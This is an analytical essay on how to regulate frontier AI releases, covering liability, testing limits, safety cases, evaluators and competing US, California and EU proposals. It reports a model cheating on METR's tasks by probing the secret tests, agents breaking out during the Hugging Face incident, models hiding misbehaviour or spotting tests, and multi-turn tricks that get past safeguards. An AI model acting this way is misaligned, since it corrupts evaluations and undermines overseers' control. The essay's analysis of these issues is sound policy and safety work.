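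Finally, whether the company could pay depends on the size of the catastrophe. The Common Dreams article puts Anthropic's expected valuation near $2 trillion, so the company could probably pay many times over for $1 billion in damage, the minimum in the FRONTIER Act's definition. Courts award damages after air crashes even though money can't bring back the dead. The premise that nobody can pay for a catastrophe is therefore false for the smaller disasters that the bills cover.

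In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the Covid pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. No AI company could pay for a disaster that large. The law also limits shareholders' losses to the amount they invested, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster costs them nothing extra.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $16 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $5 billion, society would want the company to buy it, but a company that cared only about its own losses would refuse.

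The threat of having to pay victims could make developers careful even if no payment could make up for a catastrophe. But that threat stops growing just when the danger becomes most serious, and this matters more than whether money can console the victims.

To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the risk it took while it still has the money. He would also require developers to carry insurance. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might be a test case, since the direct damage seems small compared with what a more capable swarm of agents might do.

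I find Weil's idea hard to dismiss, but it works only if small accidents happen before a disaster. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, which even experts can't do reliably. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, but Weil's idea may require them to be thousands of times the compensation.

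Compulsory insurance would also make liability more like approval. If a developer couldn't release a model without insurance, and no insurer would cover the model until its own experts had tested it, insurers would decide which models were released.

The critics would keep liability. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal licence that would require both outside evaluation before release and insurance in proportion to the plausible harm. Directors who certified a model without due care would be personally liable. A director couldn't pay $16 trillion either, but directors who could lose their house and career have a reason to be careful that a shareholder with a small stake lacks.

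### Has disclosure had a fair chance?

When Amodei published his essay, only California's law was in force, and no state had published a summary of incidents. Amodei doesn't claim these laws had failed, and he couldn't have known whether they would fail.

A supporter of disclosure could point to Mythos Preview as a case where disclosure worked. The public knows about the model's abilities because Anthropic described them and let AISI test it. Legislators then had better evidence than in 2023, which is what disclosure was supposed to provide. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, and a less open company might not have.

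Part of the case against relying on disclosure doesn't depend on how well the laws work, because even if developers complied perfectly, they would still decide whether to release their models. But the objection is right that it will take time to learn whether publicity makes developers careful enough that nobody needs to stop them, because there is hardly any evidence yet.

Models could become much better at cyber tasks before New York's first incident summary, which is due in January 2028, 19 months after Amodei's essay. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend continued for those 19 months, the length would double about four times, and models could complete tasks about 16 times as long. AISI doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, and the estimate rests on a small number of long tasks. But the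 models AISI tested after making the estimate did better than the trend.

This is a good reason not to wait, but if the technology changes that quickly, a detailed law from 2026 will be out of date by 2028, just as Amodei feared laws from 2023 would be. His argument from speed therefore supports giving an authority the power to act and to revise its tests, rather than writing today's tests into a statute.

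### What Anthropic stands to gain

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and strict rules can keep new competitors out. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale in early June and released Fable 5 in the same week as the essay.

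Some of the details don't fit this suspicion well. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, which would include Anthropic and exempt most start-ups. A government power to block releases would also be an odd request shortly before selling shares, since investors would worry that officials might block the company's next product. On the other hand, Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants to make compulsory, so the rules might add less to its costs than to those of a rival that doesn't.

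Amodei could be right even though he has money at stake, as do the companies that oppose regulation. His interest is a reason to check the claims that rest mainly on Anthropic's word, such as the thousands of software flaws, and to look closely at any rule that suits Anthropic, but not to doubt AISI's tests. When Anthropic admits that it can't tell how dangerous its models are in biology, or weakens its promise to pause, it gives evidence against its own interest, which is usually easier to believe.

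## Whether tests can show that a model is safe to release

Anyone approving a model needs to know what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much risk remains once people are using it. Developers tend to report all of this as "safety evaluations", although a model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Weak safeguards may be acceptable in a model that can't provide dangerous information, and a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent may be fit for release if hardly anyone can get the explanation out of it.

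### What a model can do

Testers measure capability by giving a model questions or tasks, from biology exams to simulated attacks like the ones AISI ran on Mythos Preview. They prefer to test a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts.

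One widely used measure of general ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

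In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored the cheating:

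| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of handling cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering skill for finding a loophole. Excluding cheated attempts removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a very capable model.

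METR didn't regard any of the figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't far ahead of other models. This judgement seems reasonable, but METR, an outside evaluator, had to rely partly on the developer's own numbers.

Suppose a law required approval for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need approval under two of the scoring methods, but not under METR's usual one. The authority could fix the method in advance, as the FAA does when it agrees on tests with a manufacturer. Developers would then know how their models would be scored, but the method might still be wrong.

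METR also has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, so one lucky success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Long tasks are expensive because somebody has to invent them, keep the answers secret and find experts to do them. If three experts each attempted 100 new tasks of 40 hours, they would need 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. That would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a government or a group of developers could pay for it. But models would keep improving while people prepared the tasks.

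### Whether the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also watch for suspicious accounts and use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. People test these safeguards by trying to get around them, which is called red-teaming. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

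The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is the easiest result to report. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper from November 2026 argues that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A user can start with harmless questions and change the context gradually, so a model that refuses a request in the first message may accept it in the tenth.

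Safeguards that pass every test can still fail many times in use. Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get help with a weapon, and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million attempts by real users would still produce about 1,000 failures.

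The true rate could be far lower, perhaps zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. A computer could make that many, but another program would have to judge the answers, and it might miss the few harmful ones.

Tests of a model can miss rare failures for the same reason that drug trials miss rare side effects: they cover too few cases. If 1,000 people got past a released model's safeguards, most would probably be curious or incompetent, but one serious attacker might be enough to cause great harm.

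The calculation also overstates what the tests show, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real ones. If the testers tried 300 versions each of ten basic tricks, they may have learned little more than they would from ten attempts. Ten attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Real attackers search for weaknesses and share what they find, so a trick that works once may work for everyone who copies it. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

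Safeguard tests can still find weaknesses for the developer to fix, and a model that resists skilled attackers for months is probably harder to misuse than one they break within an hour. But the tests can't guarantee that the safeguards will hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out safeguards against weapons that the company expects to maintain, but the company warns that it can't give guarantees when attackers continually adapt.

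### How aviation gets to one in a billion

Aviation regulators want much lower failure rates than anyone could prove by testing. Under long-standing FAA guidance for airliners, any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on past accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in aircraft systems. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so for new designs to be no worse than old ones, each failure could happen only about once in a billion hours.

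To show this by flying, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. The FAA requires 300 hours of reliability flights for some new aircraft, but by themselves these would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in a hundred hours.

Engineers deal with this by analysing the aircraft in parts. Suppose it has two hydraulic systems, and testing shows that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the target. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as an engine fire, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often. Engineers therefore look hard for shared causes, and FAA rules don't allow any single failure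 to be catastrophic.

The analysis can still be wrong. A single faulty sensor could falsely activate the new flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct this, but on two flights they didn't manage to, and the planes crashed.

AI developers have something like aviation's redundancy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including training, monitoring and sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. If three layers each independently missed one attack in a hundred, only one in a million would get through. But attackers choose their requests, and one that is cleverly disguised might fool every layer, especially if the layers rely on similar models. An aircraft engineer would recognise the package store that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging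 Face break-in as a shared cause of failure.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment and contact other agents. This is a sensible way to look for such gaps, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that an authority could use in a calculation like the one for hydraulics.

Aircraft software may be a closer comparison than hydraulics, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Regulators rely largely on how the manufacturer wrote and checked it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes DO-178C, an aviation standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. An engineer can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out, and then to the tests of that code. An AI developer can keep good records of how it trained a model, but it can't point to the lines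 of code that make the model refuse to help a terrorist, because that behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together.

AI systems have some redundancy and could have much better records, but they have no equivalent of the analysis that lets a regulator accept an estimate of one failure in a billion hours.

### How much risk remains in use

For deliberate misuse, an authority could estimate the remaining risk like this:

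expected extra harm per year = serious attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × increase in the chance of success × harm if an attack succeeds.

Suppose that 100 groups a year seriously try to use a model for a biological attack, that one in ten gets past the safeguards, and that the model's help raises a group's chance of success by one percentage point. The model would then cause about one extra successful attack every ten years. With only ten groups a year, it would cause about one a century. Safeguard tests give some evidence about how often groups would get past the safeguards, and capability tests give some evidence about how much the model would help them. Neither kind of test measures how many groups will try, which is a question for the police and intelligence agencies, or how much harm an attack would do, which depends partly on hospitals and vaccines.

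The formula also treats one model in isolation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that the first version of Anthropic's framework didn't deal adequately with catastrophes caused by several models together or by a long chain of events. She also found that companies lacked a rigorous justification for their numerical thresholds. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but both problems are still hard to solve.

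When a model acts on its own, the best evidence of whether it is safe may come from watching it in limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using a model designed for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

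OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but it gives some reason to think that tests can predict behaviour if they resemble real work in length and variety. The old tests evidently didn't. An authority could learn from this by approving a model for a small group of users first and asking for new evidence before a wider release. (This wouldn't work for open weights.)

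A test that finds little bad behaviour is also harder to interpret than one that finds a lot. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because a company that catches these would probably catch worse. METR might worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR thinks ordinary tests before deployment can't determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

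### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, many researchers want developers to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A developer who cites a test score of 83 per cent in a safety case has to explain why that score is good enough, whereas a test report can leave the reader to interpret it.

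A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that selling access to a model won't significantly increase the chance of a biological attack. The developer divides it into smaller claims:

- Customers can't get useful help past the safeguards.
- Thieves can't copy the weights.
- If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the company will notice and stop it quickly.

The developer lists its evidence for each claim, such as red-teaming results or a security audit, and states its assumptions. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part of the argument. For example, if the company moved its weights to another data centre after the security audit, the claim about thieves no longer has support, however good the red-teaming was.

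In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Inability is the simplest argument because capability tests can support it directly, but it fails as models improve, as Anthropic has already found in biology.

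Anthropic bases its recommendations for the industry on such arguments because it can't yet specify which tests will be needed. It wants developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each level of capability, and third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It admits that people may differ a lot about what counts as good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments, so reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

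*Certified Safe* proposes a process closer to aircraft certification, in which the regulator writes a list of requirements during training and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. Its author says the main difficulties include writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments. A safety case doesn't require a complete list, but it gives reviewers more discretion and makes them easier to fool with a well-written argument.

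Experience in other industries shows that a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite a similar finding about Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance left room for the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

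OpenAI adopted the idea for training after its agents' summer break-ins. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI would like the documentation to be as good as a safety case, but calls this "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

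As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone outside the group that wrote the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

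These rules would probably have helped in June, when staff saw agents exchanging messages through the package store and let the test continue. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By mid-November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. This is quite close to an approval system, though OpenAI approves its own models.

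### Who can do the testing

An outside authority would need people who can examine all this, and there aren't many. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, studied a plan for federal rules that OpenAI published in June 2026. It found that the plan depended on things that don't exist yet, including a body of certified assessors and agreed ways to measure loss of control, or even cyber and biological capability. The institute counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that, with so few, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

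The two best-known government evaluators are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the leading developers are in the US, but according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

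Besides its money problems, CAISI has struggled to keep a director. The one appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that politicians will soften its findings. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

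AISI is in a better position, and its tests of Mythos Preview show that a government body can produce useful evidence that goes beyond the developer's claims. But it too relies on developers for voluntary access.

Private evaluators depend on developers even more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a version without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

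After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
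- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

The evaluators can see much more than METR could in June, including source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on the task. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

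According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not of findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

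Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work, to assess four claims about whether models subvert their developers. If each of three other risks took as much effort, and five developers needed the same examination, one round would take 40 person-years. An authority could hire enough people to do this, but it would have to compete with developers for them in a small field. It would also need to repeat much of the work for each new model.

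### What follows from weak tests

One conclusion is that approval would be meaningless. If an authority can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, it will either approve nearly everything or refuse models by guesswork. Approval could even do harm, because customers might become less careful and a developer could cite it in court. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the columnist doubts that anyone can truly certify a model as "safe". He compares AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of mistakes, and adds that if the worst fears about AI are right, learning that way would be too dangerous.

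Other people think weak tests are a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the model, the computing power and most of the experts, and if it can't sell the model without better evidence, it has a strong incentive to develop better tests. If the government has to prove danger, the developer has an incentive not to improve the tests, because it benefits when nobody can measure a risk.

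The burden of proof matters more when tests are weaker, because with perfect tests it would hardly matter who had to prove what. This refutes the claim that requiring approval would make no difference. But critics can reply that if nobody can prove that any frontier model is safe, a rule that demands proof is a ban. Anyone who wants developers to bear the burden should therefore specify what evidence would be enough.

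Tests can give good reasons to refuse a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor. Comparing two models is easier than measuring the absolute safety of one, because flaws in the tests may affect both about equally. An authority could use such comparisons as a warning, although each model in a long series could pass while being slightly worse than the one before.

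An authority could also approve a narrow release on less evidence than a broad one. If only a few hundred customers would use a model, and only on the developer's own computers, the developer might just need to show that it would notice problems and could switch the model off. To release the weights of a model with advanced biological capabilities, the developer would need a convincing argument that the model was harmless even without safeguards. Current tests can seldom support that argument, so a legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers should expect the authority to refuse some harmless models.

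## Who could stop a release under the main proposals

Tests seldom show conclusively whether a frontier model is safe to release, so competent people can disagree about the same results. Legislators have to decide who gets the final say, and one example shows how much the main proposals differ on this.

Suppose a developer plans to start selling a model on 1 March. In February an outside evaluator spends two weeks trying to get past the model's biological safeguards and succeeds in 4 of 50 attempts, usually by splitting a dangerous request into many harmless-looking questions. A biologist on the evaluator's team thinks the answers would save a trained person months of work on a virus. The developer disagrees, saying that a graduate student could find most of the answers in a library, that it has since fixed the weakness, and that its staff would have noticed the account and closed it.

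An evaluator and a developer can honestly disagree about releasing a model, since neither can prove whether anybody would use it to kill people. In the United States today, the developer could release it anyway, because no federal law requires permission and the June 2026 executive order made government testing voluntary.

### California's private verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI companies. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

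Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company during the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe how to remedy any deficiencies. A verification organisation may charge the company it examines, but the fee can't depend on the result.

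But no developer has to hire one. The law expressly does not require an audit to develop or deploy a model in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

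Even if the evaluator in the example were a designated verifier with an excellent reputation, the developer could still start selling the model on 1 March. The public might never learn of the finding, because SB 53 doesn't clearly require the developer to publish it.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. But if a developer released a model after a bad audit, the plaintiff could use that audit as evidence, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission one.

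The two laws mainly serve to build a profession that a later law could use. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own system while national and international standards were still developing, but Newsom wanted to go faster. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria, and he moved the deadline to May 2027. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refer to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to agents that had got past their developers' security.

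### Compulsory tests without a power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a stronger, national rule. The most capable models would have to be evaluated before public release by CAISI, the federal testing centre now called CAISSI. The requirement would begin only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. Its staff would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed, and then recommend improvements. The developer would decide whether to release the model, because the centre couldn't approve or block it, and would then publish the findings and its response.

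In the example, CAISSI would report that the safeguards had failed in 4 of 50 attempts and perhaps recommend a stricter filter. The developer could publish this with its reply and release the model on 1 March as planned. This improves on SB 813 because the developer couldn't avoid the test or keep the result secret. Many companies would hesitate to release a model the day after publishing a government warning about biological weapons, especially since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, but the developer that most needs to be stopped may be the least likely to hesitate.

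OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If the centre missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty, and there would be no findings to publish. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) calls this the point where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". She notes that the requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest. If developers submitted twelve models in a year and the centre could evaluate only eight in time, developers could release the other four without a finished evaluation, and those might include the most dangerous one.

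A developer could also benefit from answering the centre's questions slowly. OpenAI doesn't specify whether time spent waiting for information would count towards the deadline, so Congress would have to decide. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension, after which the developer would be free to release. More money would also help. She says a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the centre, though at that level the centre would still have to compete with industry salaries for scarce experts.

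OpenAI's plan is stricter about government purchases. It would prohibit federal agencies from using a frontier system on government computers unless the system had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose evaluation was late might therefore be able to sell its model to the public but not to the government. Companies that want federal contracts would have a reason to help the centre finish the evaluation.

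OpenAI would withhold the power to block a release mainly because it doesn't want a single institution to act as gatekeeper. It also says that CAISSI is new and should take on responsibilities gradually. Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the release decision is a legitimate aim, but she thinks doing so removes the only way to stop a release outright. Her objection seems right for catastrophic risks, since neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can reverse an epidemic.

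In September OpenAI's head of global affairs used stronger language. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But he named the June plan as the way to achieve this and didn't ask for a federal power to block releases, though readers could easily take "mandatory" to mean that he had. He also wrote that OpenAI expects to support bills that "materially" improve safety even if it would have designed them differently, so the company might accept such a power.

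The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also comes closer to requiring a test than to requiring approval. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and give the department the material it requested, and nobody could deploy an advanced system without doing both. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard for models to meet and includes no step at which the department approves them. It is therefore more accurate to describe the bill as a duty to submit to testing, as MacKenzie does, than as a ban until the model meets safety criteria, as Nextgov does.

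A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model in the example, whatever the department thought of its biological safeguards. The bill is less clear about what would happen if the department were late in finishing its tests. It sets no time limit for testing a particular model, and a lawyer might reasonably doubt whether a company has "participated" in a programme that hasn't finished testing its model. Facing a fine of $1 million a day, some developers would probably wait, which would give the department a power to delay releases that the bill doesn't clearly give it.

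Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors meant the programme to be temporary. The department would have about a year to propose a permanent system of federal oversight, and Congress could then choose to require safety approval before release.

### An agency that has to find a violation

Amodei wants the government to be able to stop dangerous releases, and he compares this to how it regulates aircraft. His company's detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* published in June (Anthropic, 2026), is much weaker than aircraft certification.

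Under the framework, a large developer would test its own models for the four risks on Amodei's list. It would publish a system card for each significantly more capable model and, every six months, a risk report covering all its models. It would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator "regularly". The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and could ask questions. It would publish a review of the latest risk report, including any disagreement about how large the risks are. The developer couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing criticism, but the evaluator would have to protect confidential information.

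None of this has to happen before a given release. Suppose the developer published a risk report on 28 February and released its new model the next day with a system card. The next risk report wouldn't be due until the end of August. If the evaluator then needed a month to review it, the model could have been on sale for seven months before the public saw an independent view of the developer's full assessment. A regular reviewer might well examine the model earlier, but Anthropic doesn't propose delaying the release for that.

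Anthropic then describes ways to "block or deter" unsafe models, which it offers as possible approaches. It recommends the reports and evaluations more firmly. In the main version, a government agency would read the published material and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
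- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The example could fit the fourth violation, but only if the evaluator concluded that the whole system posed a significant risk of catastrophe, after allowing for the developer's monitoring and for how much the answers would help an attacker. If the evaluator wrote only that the safeguards had failed in 4 of 50 attempts, the agency would have no violation to act on. If the evaluator did find a significant risk, the agency could act even though the developer disagreed.

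Under a limit on its discretion that Anthropic suggests, the agency couldn't substitute its own judgement for the evaluator's. If the evaluator sided with the developer and the agency's biologists were alarmed, they could object that the evaluator lacked qualifications, independence, time or access, but not simply that it was wrong. Developers would therefore have an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It would also like the government to be able to do the evaluations itself eventually.

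The possible penalties are fines, a ban on deploying "further" models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Read literally, the ban would apply to the developer's next model, while the model with weak safeguards would stay available unless the case was extreme. This may just be loose drafting, since the framework isn't a bill, but a legislature that copied the wording could end up blocking the wrong model.

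Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for any penalty, and Anthropic chose this option for its later draft bill. If the danger were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A developer could challenge penalties through fast judicial review. Anthropic sets no deadline for the agency's review, and if the agency is slow, the model stays available.

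An aircraft manufacturer can't deliver its first aircraft until the FAA itself has found that the design complies. Khan likens Anthropic's plan to the FAA's system, with a government that could stop a model from being released, or have it withdrawn, if it failed its tests. Her comparison fits Amodei's essay better than the text of the framework. The framework most closely resembles the regulation of American cars, because in both the company certifies its own product and the authority has to find a fault to intervene. Anthropic would also require an outside reviewer, which carmakers don't have.

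There are good reasons for this caution. If an agency could block any model it considered dangerous, officials could use that power to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. Anthropic therefore wants the agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. With today's tests, a rule requiring proof of safety might also prevent every release. These are arguments for regulating frontier models less strictly than aircraft, and Anthropic would be clearer if it presented them that way.

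### Europe and the recommendations for California

The European Commission can already do some of what Anthropic proposes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a model. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores one of these orders, which the Act calls "requests", can face fines.

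A developer that has signed the Code of Practice should send the AI Office its own report on the model together with any available reports from its outside evaluators. In the example, the office would probably have both sides of the argument by 1 March. The release wouldn't need the office's approval, so the model would go on sale in Europe while officials read the documents. The law sets no deadline for them to finish.

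If the Commission shared the evaluator's concern, it could run its own tests. To order the developer to reduce the risk, it would need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It might first talk to the developer and accept a binding promise, such as to add a stricter filter within two weeks. The Commission can rely on its own assessment, unlike the agency in Anthropic's plan, and doesn't have to ask a judge first. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts, but would normally have to obey it in the meantime unless a court suspended it.

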